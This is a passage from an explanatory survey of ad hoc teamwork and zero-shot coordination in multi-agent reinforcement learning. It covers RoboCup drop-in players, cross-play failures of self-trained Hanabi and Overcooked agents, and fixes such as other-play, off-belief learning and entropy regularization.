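Most robots in the Standard Platform League went to the ball if they were closest and otherwise took a supporting position. Good drop-in players differed more in how they treated other robots' messages. Some robots had lost track of where they were and broadcast wrong positions throughout a game. B-Human's robot compared each teammate's reports of the ball with its own sightings and trusted a teammate only after several reports matched. Robots that checked messages this way generally did well, but the robot that came fifth in 2015 ignored all messages and simply looked for the ball and kicked it.

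Practice is another likely cause. The top four robots of 2015 had all played in a drop-in event at the German Open a few months earlier, so they were not entirely unfamiliar with one another. Yet when those four and the fifth-placed robot formed an all-star team, several of them repeatedly went for the ball at the same time. Genter and colleagues suggest that the programmers had designed the robots to guard against weak teammates, and that the robots could not adjust to good ones.

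A skilled agent could do better by relying less on its team. In the 3D simulation league, MacAlpine and colleagues tested a version of their agent that dribbled but never kicked. Its average goal difference rose from 0.78 to 1.37. Passes to weaker teammates often wasted the ball, so an agent could improve its goal difference by keeping it.

MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, tried to separate teamwork from skill. They first had teams made up entirely of copies play each other. Write $g(a,b)$ for the average number of goals by which a team of agent $a$ beats a team of agent $b$. With $N$ agents in the challenge and $K$ players on each side, the result that skill alone predicts for agent $a$ in mixed teams is

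$$\text{skill}(a) = \frac{1}{K(N-1)} \sum_{b \neq a} g(a,b)$$

An agent's teamwork score is its actual average goal difference in drop-in games minus this prediction.

They checked the measure on ten agents with known faults. Five walked at different speeds and left the ball to a closer teammate. The other five walked at the same five speeds but went for the ball even when an unfamiliar teammate was closer or already there. In drop-in games, the fastest of these interfering agents averaged 0.109, ahead of the slowest considerate agent at −0.055. The teamwork scores reversed that order, with −0.074 for the interfering agent and 0.119 for the considerate one. All five considerate agents had higher teamwork scores than all five interfering ones.

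The measure overrates weak agents when skill varies widely, so MacAlpine and Stone added a correction based on reference agents with equal teamwork. They then applied it to the ten agents from the 2015 3D challenge. Only three scored above the reference agents, and most of the low scorers interfered with their teammates when going to the ball.

The prediction is based on games played by teams of copies, so it includes how well copies coordinate with each other. An agent that relies on private conventions will look skilled in those games and then lose teamwork points when it plays with strangers. This makes the score useful for judging first meetings, because it reflects the gap between self-play and cross-play.

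Genter and colleagues had expected to apply published research on ad hoc teamwork directly, but found that its assumptions often failed on real robots. A drop-in player knew nothing about its teammates at the start and had no separate learning phase, so it could learn only from brief, noisy observations during a game.

### When inference goes wrong

Even with perfect observations, a type-based agent can fail if its partner is not on its list of types. In the loose-ball example, the partner might strictly alternate, waiting for one ball and going for the next. Each wait lowers the newcomer's probability that the partner is a chaser to 0.20, and each run raises it back to 0.50. The newcomer therefore puts the chance of a run at 50% just before the partner waits and at 32% just before it runs. The newcomer always waits, so it earns 1 on every second ball, an average of 0.5. An agent that spotted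 the pattern could earn 1 every time. More observation won't help the newcomer, because neither type on its list can represent the pattern.

With some partners, an agent's first move can permanently lower its payoff before it has learned anything about them. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes an agent, Alice, who has two actions and one of two possible partners. One partner earns her 2 per round as long as she plays the first action. If she ever plays the second, he switches permanently to a safe action that earns her only 1. The other partner does the same with the actions reversed. Even if Alice knows both types perfectly, she must make her first move without knowing which one she has, so she can guarantee at most an expected 1.5 per round. Loftin and Oliehoek acknowledge that such an unforgiving partner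 may seem unrealistic, but they think an agent might reasonably fall back on a safe strategy when its partner first behaves unexpectedly.

Adaptation can also fail when the partner is adapting too. When two copies of the loose-ball newcomer play together, each believes that the other is either a chaser or a holder. Both wait for the first two balls. Each then concludes that the other is probably a holder, so both go for the third ball and collide. The collision makes each suspect again that the other is a chaser, so both wait. They keep alternating between waiting and colliding, for an average score of −1. Each applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the types it considers don't include a partner that is making inferences about it.

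A small difference between the agents solves the problem here. If one of them starts with a 20% probability that its teammate is a chaser, instead of 50%, it goes for the second ball while the other waits. Each then sees the other act as expected, and they win every ball from then on. Separately built agents might therefore do better than copies in this case.

Another approach is to lead the partner. Stone and colleagues describe a slot-machine problem in which a teacher knows the average payouts of three machines and a learner does not. They take turns and can see each other's results. Only the teacher can use the best machine, and the learner always picks whichever of the other two has the better record so far. Suppose the three machines pay 10, 8 and 4 on average. By bad luck, the learner got 3 from the machine that averages 8 and 5 from the one that averages 4, so it will choose the worse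 machine next. If the teacher plays the middle machine once and it pays 8, the learner's record for that machine rises to 5.5, and the learner switches to it. The teacher gives up about 2 points once, and the learner gains about 4 on each later turn. This works only because the teacher knows exactly how the learner chooses.

### No method works with every adaptive partner

Loftin and Oliehoek proved that Alice cannot avoid these difficulties just by using a better learning method. Their theorem uses a repeated lever game in which all $N$ levers are worth 1, the game never ends, and Alice knows the payoffs. Her partner Bob is "open-ended", which means that whatever has happened so far, if Alice commits to one lever for good, her long-run average payoff will settle at a value that depends only on that lever. This rules out the unforgiving partners described above.

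Alice's regret is the average she could have earned by always pulling the best single lever, minus the average her learning method actually earns. For any learning method and any $N \geq 3$, there is an open-ended Bob who makes her regret at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With ten levers this is almost 0.32, in a game where the most she can earn per round is 1.

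The proof constructs a Bob for each kind of method. Suppose Alice's method always settles on a lever eventually. Bob pulls at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he pulls the lever she was least likely to settle on whenever she has just pulled it, and otherwise keeps pulling at random. She has probably settled on a different lever, where she matches him one time in $N$, and she never finds out that the other lever would have matched him more often.

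If she instead never stops experimenting, Bob calculates how long she is likely to stay with each lever before trying another, and he starts matching her only after that time has passed. Any lever would have earned her 1 per round in the long run if she had stayed with it, but she almost always leaves too soon. If her method only sometimes leads her to settle on one lever, Bob uses whichever of the two strategies hurts her more.

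The result describes a worst case, in which Bob knows Alice's method in full and is designed to defeat it, as few real partners would be. It also requires the game to last forever. If Alice's method might either settle or keep experimenting, it may be impossible for any computer program to carry out Bob's calculation. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some programmable method could succeed with every programmable, open-ended partner.

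They also criticize earlier guarantees on more practical grounds, for assuming that Alice can judge a strategy by trying it for a fixed time, or for a time that grows only slowly. That assumption fails for many ordinary learners. In fictitious play, for instance, an agent chooses the best reply to everything its partner has done so far. If Alice has pulled one lever for 100 rounds, she must pull another for about 100 more before such a partner follows her. After 1,000 rounds, she would need about 1,000 more.

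Some restriction on the partner is therefore unavoidable. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that Bob adapts only when he expects to benefit, or that he reasons only a few levels deep about what Alice will do. A list of types is a stronger restriction. It allows quick inference, but only with partners that resemble a type on the list.

### Inferring a strategy during play

Recent systems keep this approach but generate the types automatically. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pool of artificially generated partners. Researchers often train a single agent to cooperate with a whole pool of this kind, but Ni and colleagues argue that such an agent tends to learn a compromise that works passably with every partner, without adapting to any of them.

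Ni and colleagues first sort the pool of agents into groups. To measure the similarity of two pairs from separate training runs, they divide the pairs' total cross-play score by their total self-play score. If each original pair scores 10 and each mixed pair scores 9, the similarity is 18/20, or 0.9. If each mixed pair scores 1, it is 0.1. A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs, and the researchers train a specialist agent for each group. During play, a neural network estimates what the new partner intends to do, such as fetch an onion in a cooking game. The system finds the group that best fits these intentions and switches to its specialist.

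A signaling game of 16 rounds illustrates the problem. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, but either player can opt out of a round for 0 points. After each round, Bob learns the true number. Each separately trained Alice may use a different code, and there are 24 ways to pair four letters with four numbers. A blind guess loses 0.5 points on average, so Bob should opt out at first and watch. Once he has seen the letters for three different numbers, he can work out the fourth.

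A single generalist Bob did about as well as the system that switches between specialists when the training pool was small, but fell behind as the pool grew. The switching system also did better in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, and its lead again grew with the pool. Training on more types therefore helped only when the agent had an explicit way to choose among them.

Other recent systems differ mainly in when they learn about the partner and how they use what they infer. According to Ni and colleagues, PECAN and PALM rely on earlier episodes with the same partner, so they don't solve the problem of a first meeting. TSF and MESH adapt within a single episode by checking how well each strategy in a library explains the partner's recent actions. TSF selects one strategy, while MESH uses a weighted blend of several, which is closer to acting on the full mixture of types.

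In the signaling game, Ni and colleagues tested Bob with held-out partners, agents that were not used in training. The same algorithm had generated both the training Alices and the held-out ones, so the test shows that the system can recognize new members of a familiar population. It provides much less evidence about how the system would handle a partner from another developer, whose strategy may not resemble any group in the pool.

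## Agents trained with copies of themselves fail with strangers, 2017 to 2020

While some researchers were designing agents for unfamiliar teammates, most of those working on deep reinforcement learning trained and tested their agents in fixed groups. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network in place of the table of values that Tan's hunters kept, so an agent can learn games with too many situations to list. From 2017, several research teams paired agents that played such games well with partners from outside their training run.

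### Swapping partners between training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents as independent learners in small grid worlds. In their laser tag game, an agent sees 17 cells ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and can fire a beam of light. Hitting the other player twice earns a point and sends that player back to a starting position.

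Lanctot and colleagues repeated the training several times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They recorded the results in a square table called a joint-policy correlation matrix. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 games, when player 1 comes from run $i$ and player 2 from run $j$. The diagonal cells hold the rewards of partners that trained together, and the rest hold those of strangers from different runs.

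If $\bar{D}$ is the average of the diagonal cells and $\bar{O}$ the average of the others, the average proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average self-play score and $\bar{O}$ is the cross-play score. For the lever game the loss is (1 − 0.11)/1, or 89%. The formula makes sense only when rewards cannot be negative. In the greeting game, where players lose a point for mismatched greetings, it would give a loss of 200%.

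| Game and map | Trained together | From separate runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The two averages for small3 actually give 60.7%, slightly less than the published loss.)

On the smallest laser tag map, agents could see almost everything but still lost a third of their reward when paired with strangers. The loss grew on larger maps, where each agent saw a smaller share of the world. Swapping partners hardly mattered in gathering, where agents pick up apples, or in pathfind, where both agents earn a point once both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presumed that neither game requires much coordination, which would explain the small effect.

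"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" (2017) concluded that independent learners overfit to their partners, meaning that a policy fits one partner's behavior so closely that it works badly with any other. The paper proposed training each agent against a mixture of earlier policies. On the laser tag map small4, this raised the combined reward of agents that had not trained together from 5.71 to 15.90, while the reward of partners that had trained together fell only from 20.15 to 18.72.

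In laser tag, however, an agent scores by tagging the other player, so a lower combined reward means that strangers tagged each other less often. The experiment shows how much a policy can depend on its training partner, but it doesn't show two agents failing at a goal they share.

### Hanabi and its private codes

In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed a test in which the players do share a goal. Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one color or one rank in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. The group loses one of its three lives when a player plays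 a card out of order. It earns a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all its lives.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the color and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that uses ranks to point out playable cards. If the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and its partner has just drawn the red 3, the agent hints "3". The partner doesn't know the card's color but plays it anyway, because it assumes the hint would otherwise be pointless.

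Agents trained together only need to understand each other, so they can settle on a signal whose meaning nobody would guess as easily as one that a person might guess. In the card game Hanabi, Bard and colleagues found that one of their agents used color hints to mean that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another agent, trained separately with the same method, used different colors to indicate which card to play.

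The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA) method averaged 22.73 points in two-player Hanabi self-play after 20 billion turns of training. To test mixed teams, Bard and colleagues took the ten best agents from 50 independent ACHA runs and added one trained by another method, Rainbow. Every agent scored at least 20 when paired with itself. Scores dropped sharply when different agents played together, over 1,000 games per pair, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other agent. Scores collapsed similarly in the four-player game when one agent joined three copies of another.

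Using only the ten best runs was important because about a third of the two-player runs had stalled below 15 points. In a pool of all 50, low scores could have come from weak play as well as poor coordination.

Bard and colleagues took the results to show that current methods learned brittle policies, and argued that agents would need to reason about what their partners believe and intend. Scores fell further because these agents could not adapt to a partner by watching it play, and because a group that loses its third life scores 0, even with 15 cards on the stacks. Bard and colleagues report that this scoring rule made a considerable difference in mixed teams.

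Hand-written programs can depend on shared conventions too. SmartBot, which plays Hanabi, infers what each player knows by assuming that everyone else is also running SmartBot. When Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA agents, it crashed every time, because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's programmer had assumed would never occur. After some simple fixes, the pairs scored 0.

### Overcooked and human partners

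In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents trained with copies of themselves could work with people. They expected these agents to struggle because an agent that counts on a perfect partner has no protection against that partner's mistakes. In their example, an agent makes a move that earns a reward of 8 if its partner continues correctly, but only 1 if the partner doesn't.

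Their test was a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. The test used five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily get in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup alone. Coordination Ring makes them travel around a loop, and in Counter Circuit, passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them around it. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to different parts of the job.

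Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play and others in a population of three, whose members practiced with one another. They also recorded people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and divided the recordings into two sets. They trained a network on one set to imitate human moves and used it as the training partner for a "human-aware" agent. A second network, trained on the other set, stood in for a human during testing.

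The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves, but with the simulated human they struggled to match even the network that imitated people. The human-aware agent did much better. Part of the drop from self-play was unavoidable because the simulated human was a weaker cook than the agents, so Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the simulated human to see how well a prepared partner could do. The self-play agents fell far short of that agent too.

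The test with real people gave a similar but weaker result. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in two. Its overall advantage over self-play agents was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had removed 41 games, many because participants seemed to be provoking the agent rather than cooking. With those games included, the advantage just missed significance (p = 0.06).

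People may have compensated for some of the self-play agents' failures by adapting to them. In Cramped Room, such an agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person stood in the way. People learned to move, but the simulated human could not learn during a game. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots. When a person started filling the other, the agent stood waiting for a soup from its usual pot.

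Carroll and colleagues concluded that developers of cooperative agents should account for human behavior during training, even if their model of it is crude.

### Twelve Hanabi agents

Hu and colleagues, who devised the lever game, published a full cross-play matrix for Hanabi in 2020. They trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading learning method for the game, using four network designs and three seeds for each. Each pair played 10,000 games. The average score was 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, a drop of 89.5%, almost the same as in the lever game. Leaving out the worst agent raised the cross-play score only to 3.02, so the low average was not due to one bad run.

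The agents' habits help explain the low scores. One agent hinted a certain color to make its partner discard its first card. The partner it did worst with took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. A team can lose all its lives after a few misreadings like that.

Hu and colleagues gave the SAD agents an extra training task, which was to predict whether each card was playable or safe to discard. The average self-play score barely changed, at 24.09, but the average cross-play score rose to 17.65. The researchers thought the task encouraged agents to rely on literal information about the cards.

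Hu and colleagues' cross-play average of 2.52 also depends on which agents they paired. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten SAD agents that differed only in their random seeds and got a cross-play average of 14.12. Hu and colleagues had deliberately varied the network design too, which probably made their agents less alike, though the two studies also differed in other training details.

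Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with a published self-play agent. The agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seeds. With people it averaged 9.15, even though players in this test kept their points when they lost all their lives, which happened in 85% of the games. The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play, so the low score was not due to their skill.

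Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) found an even sharper contrast in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*. Bard and colleagues had noticed that separate runs of Rainbow learned nearly the same strategy, perhaps because a Rainbow agent remembers only the last action. Canaan and colleagues trained five such agents, which averaged 18.55 with themselves and 18.80 with each other, so changing partners did not lower their average score. The same agents did very badly with simple hand-written programs, although the better programs worked well together. Two of them, Piers and VDB, averaged 17.23 as a pair.

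The hand-written programs mostly used hints for their literal content, while Rainbow agents typically treated a hint about rank as a sign that the newest card was playable. All five Rainbow agents shared that convention, so pairing them with one another could not reveal that they depended on it.

### Two causes of the drop

Most of these researchers blamed conventions, and *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives the same explanation. But an agent can also fail with a stranger because of poor state coverage. The stranger creates situations, or states, that the agent's usual partner never did, so the agent never learned what to do in them.

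Gessler, Ellis and colleagues saw this when they played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released (*OvercookedV2*, 2025). If a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. This happened because the kitchen no longer looked like one the agent had trained in. The agent could still carry out every step needed to make another soup, and the plates did not signal anything.

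The lever game shows the effect of conventions alone. Each player makes one choice before seeing anything, so no partner can put it in an unfamiliar situation. Gessler and colleagues devised a button game that shows the effect of poor coverage alone. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

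Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a convention, because odd or even gives Bob the answer whichever button Alice presses. But agents from ten self-play runs did badly when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with the Alices from all ten runs.

Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation for their own results. The network that imitated people behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may have helped by exposing the human-aware agent to more situations, whether or not the network's behavior was humanlike. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program also did much worse with the simulated human than with itself. The planner calculates a new plan from whatever position it is in, so unfamiliar positions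 could not explain its worse performance.

That is useful evidence that coverage is not the only cause, but the researchers could run the planner in only two kitchens. Much of the planner's loss seemed to occur because it modeled the human as moving as efficiently as itself. That error is not quite a clash of conventions either, since both cooks may be following the same plan at different speeds.

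Many other results fit both explanations. Yu and colleagues paired 30 Hanabi agents in all 900 combinations and estimated how often each new partner would make the same move as the agent's training partner. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this similarity (correlations from 0.87 to 0.91). This fits both explanations because a partner will make different moves whether it uses a different code or merely takes the game in an unusual direction.

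### Experiments that separate them

Gessler and colleagues separated the causes of failure in Overcooked by giving agents more varied experience without letting them practice with strangers. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play with varied starting positions. To collect these positions, they had every pair of agents in the second group play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then resumed practicing with itself, starting every game from one of the saved states. They repeated this ten times during training and gave both groups the same total amount of practice.

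The table gives the average scores of both groups in the original five kitchens, with the proportional loss worked out from them.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Loss | Varied starts: self-play / cross-play | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 1% | 259 / 255 | 2% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0% | 277 / 276 | 0% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 55% | 269 / 198 | 26% |
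| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 31% | 200 / 193 | 4% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 64% | 184 / 140 | 24% |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage caused most of the drop in Overcooked and that the original game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where varied starts removed nearly all of the loss. But in Coordination Ring, the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank only from 118 points to 71. Conventions may account for some of the remaining gap, since cooks there have to pass each other on a loop and can go around it in either direction.

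Besides improving coverage, the varied starts may have made the agents more alike, because all ten drew from one store of saved states. If most of them happened to move clockwise, the store would contain many positions from clockwise traffic, which could nudge every agent toward the same habit. The runs were no longer fully independent, even though no agent learned alongside a stranger.

Saved positions can also make it more informative to retest an agent with its own copies after it fails with a stranger, because the tester can start from the position where the trouble began. If the agent fails there even with a copy of itself, it doesn't know how to handle that position.

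Neither Bard and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues ran a test like this on their Hanabi agents, so it is unknown how much of the fall from 23.97 to 2.52 came from each cause. The conflicting hint codes show that conventions played a part. These conflicts probably also worsened the coverage problem, because a misread hint leads to a wasted card or a lost life, which puts the agents in a position that rarely arises when they use the same code.

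The two causes are again hard to separate when the partners are human. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) examined games that people played in Coordination Ring with an agent trained on several conventions. The convention that ordinary self-play produces worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. People did not all play the same way, so an agent needed to handle several conventions.

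Later papers still use both the game and the original diagnosis. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes separate self-play runs as often converging on incompatible conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) measures cross-play in the original five kitchens and tests agents with 73 people in two of them. Agents from separate runs may show no loss when paired in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, but in that same kitchen the self-play agents of 2019 waited at one pot while a person filled the other.

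## Training agents for partners they have never met, from 2020

Agents trained with a single partner came to depend on that partner's habits, so from 2020 researchers began to change how they trained agents. Some worked on zero-shot coordination, using methods meant to lead agents from separate training runs to make the same choices. Others trained one agent with so many simulated partners that a new partner's behavior should rarely be unfamiliar.

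### Other-play

Hu and colleagues designed other-play to discourage choices that separate training runs could make differently. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabeling a task's states, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, swapping the names of red and blue doesn't affect the rules or rewards. The game's five colors can be relabeled in 120 ways, counting the one that leaves every color the same.

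*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) includes a small game in which two agents choose at the same time and both receive the payoff in the cell matching their choices.

| | Agent 2 plays *A* | Agent 2 plays *B* | Agent 2 plays *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays *A* | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays *B* | −2 | 2 | 1 |
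| Agent 1 plays *C* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play ends with both agents on *A* or both on *B*, for a score of 2. Agents from runs that chose differently get −2 together, so the average across a large population of runs is 0. Other-play replaces the self-play score with

$$J_{OP}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[\,J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\,\right]$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two agents' policies, $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the second agent's policy after a relabeling drawn at random from that set. $J$ is the expected return, as before. This game has two relabelings, one that changes nothing and one that swaps *A* and *B*. If both agents play *A*, their other-play score is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. If both play *C*, their return is 1 under either relabeling, so their score is 1 and other-play trains them to choose *C*.

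In a large game, each agent draws its own random relabeling at the start of every training episode and applies it to everything it observes and does. In Hanabi, for example, one agent may see red cards where its partner sees blue ones. The pair can still use a color hint to point out certain cards, because the hint picks out the same cards whatever the color is called. But they can't learn that a red hint means "discard your first card", because the partner may see that hint as blue.

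Adding other-play raised the cross-play average of the 12 SAD agents from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also had to predict which cards were playable, other-play raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores barely changed.

Later tests of other-play were less favorable. Muglich and colleagues found that it raised cross-play scores for independent PPO only from 4.02 to 8.61. Yu and colleagues found that it lowered cross-play scores for all three learning methods they tried, including from 14.12 to 11.35 for SAD. They don't explain the drop. Their SAD agents differed only in their seeds and already worked together fairly well, so other-play had less room to improve their scores.

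Other-play also doesn't remove conventions that survive relabeling. Ranks have a fixed order, so they can't be relabeled, and agents can still build a code out of rank hints. A convention based on color hints can also survive if it treats every color the same way. One of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

### Off-belief learning

An agent can use a private code only if its partner infers more from an action than the action literally reveals. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) controls these inferences by training each agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy had taken them, usually one that picks legal actions at random. Each agent also assumes that everyone will play well from now on.

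As in the button game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, but here her signals have no built-in meaning. She can switch a light on, switch it off, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game with a score of 1. Bob can also opt out with a score of 1. Under self-play, the pair learns a code such as "on means cat" and scores 10, but two agents with opposite codes score −10.

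Off-belief learning works through the game as follows:

1. Bob sees that the light is on and asks how likely a cat would be if Alice had acted at random. A random Alice switches the light on equally often for cats and dogs, so the answer is one half.
2. Guessing is therefore worth 0 on average, and Bob opts out for 1.
3. Alice, who expects Bob to respond this way, values either light signal at 1, the same as ending the game.
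4. If she shows Bob the animal, he will guess correctly, so that choice is worth 10 − 3 = 7. She takes it.

Every run reaches the same result, and two strangers score 7. In general, an agent that has observed history $h$ values action $u$ at

$$Q(h,u) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h, \pi_0)\; Q_{\pi_1}(s,u)$$

The first factor is the probability of the full situation $s$ if the reference policy $\pi_0$ had taken all past actions. The second is the expected reward for taking $u$ in that situation if everyone then follows the new policy $\pi_1$. To estimate this, the training program samples possible situations that fit the history and simulates what happens next, so it needs a simulator that can start from any situation.

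An agent that takes every hint literally wastes information, so researchers repeat the procedure. The level 2 agent uses the level 1 policy as its reference and can infer, for example, that a partner probably had a good reason to point out a particular card. Each level depends on the one below, so separate runs should reach similar policies at each level. In two-player Hanabi, the original agents averaged 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play at level 4. Forkel and colleagues' version reached 24.35 and 24.30 at level 6, but each run took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor.

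K-level reasoning also starts from a random policy, but each level learns the best response to the level below. Hu and colleagues had trained the levels one after another in Hanabi, and their cross-play scores never exceeded 2.48. Cui and colleagues later got competitive results by training all levels at once. They argue that a level overfits to a partner that has finished training but cannot overfit to one that is still changing.

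Treating past actions as random can also remove information that an agent needs. Muglich and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each pull one of three levers at the same time, twice. Software for off-belief learning makes the agents take turns, so one pulls a lever out of the other's sight before the other pulls. The second agent assumes that the hidden pull was random, so every lever looks equally good and it chooses at random.

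### Learning the symmetries

Other-play needs someone to list a task's symmetries, which is hard outside card games. Muglich and colleagues instead have each agent learn a more loosely defined kind, called expected return symmetries. These are relabelings of actions and observations that turn any of the best self-play policies into another equally good one. They need not preserve the task's rules.

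For example, two agents might receive 1 point immediately if both choose action 0, or 1 point a step later if both choose action 1. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not a symmetry of the environment and ordinary other-play doesn't account for it. But the total reward is the same, and agents from separate training runs may learn either action. The swap is therefore an expected return symmetry, which other-play with the looser definition does cover.

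In the Hanabi experiment, each developer's program trains six self-play policies and freezes them. It then swaps two actions and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still score well. After trying 64 swaps, it keeps the 11 relabelings that best preserve the score and runs other-play with them. Five agents built this way averaged 21.64 in cross-play. Five that used all 120 color relabelings averaged 8.61, even though the researchers had given them these true symmetries.

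The learned relabelings can mix color hints with rank hints or other actions, which may be why 11 of them were more effective than 120 color swaps. The relabelings also depend on the policies the program starts with. If all six policies share a convention, the program may never find the relabeling that would reveal an alternative.

### Making agents act more randomly

Forkel and colleagues found that a standard setting in ordinary training could do much of this work. Many learning programs give an agent a small bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, so that it continues to explore. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the agent's action probabilities,

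$$H = -\sum_u \pi(u)\log \pi(u)$$

which is highest when all actions are equally likely. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

In the game with actions *A*, *B* and *C*, a large bonus keeps both agents close to random. Against a random partner, *A* and *B* each average (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0.33, while *C* always gives 1, so both agents come to favor *C* whatever their random starting values. After training, the researchers make each agent always take its most probable action, which removes the randomness but keeps the preference for *C*. In their runs, agents stopped splitting between *A* and *B* once $\alpha$ reached a value somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

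Forkel and colleagues proved that every cooperative task of this type has such a threshold. Above it, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetric actions alike. The proof covers policies stored as tables and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also claimed to prove the result for ordinary noisy training, but they found a mistake in that proof and now offer the claim as a conjecture.

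The effect on neural networks in Hanabi was still large. The table shows independent PPO with a small entropy bonus ($\alpha = 0.01$) and a large one ($\alpha = 0.05$, or $0.08$ with five players).

| Players | Small bonus: self-play / cross-play | Large bonus: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
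| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

These results cast doubt on comparisons in which a new method beats ordinary PPO with a small entropy bonus. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that risk-averse agents lose less performance than PPO agents when they change partners in a reduced Hanabi with three colors and three ranks. Both kinds of agent used an entropy coefficient of only 0.001, and the PPO agents might have done much better with a larger one.

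A large entropy bonus can also rule out good strategies that depend on a reliable partner. In the cat and dog game, suppose Bob always guesses after Alice shows him the animal, but his randomness means he is correct only with probability $p$. Showing him the animal then earns $20p - 13$ points on average, which is more than the 1 point for ending the game if $p$ is above 0.70. If the penalty for showing the animal is 8 points instead of 3, $p$ must be above 0.95. Forkel and colleagues found that strong entropy regularization produced the best compatible strategy with the 3-point penalty but failed with the 8-point penalty, where Alice ended the game for 1 point.

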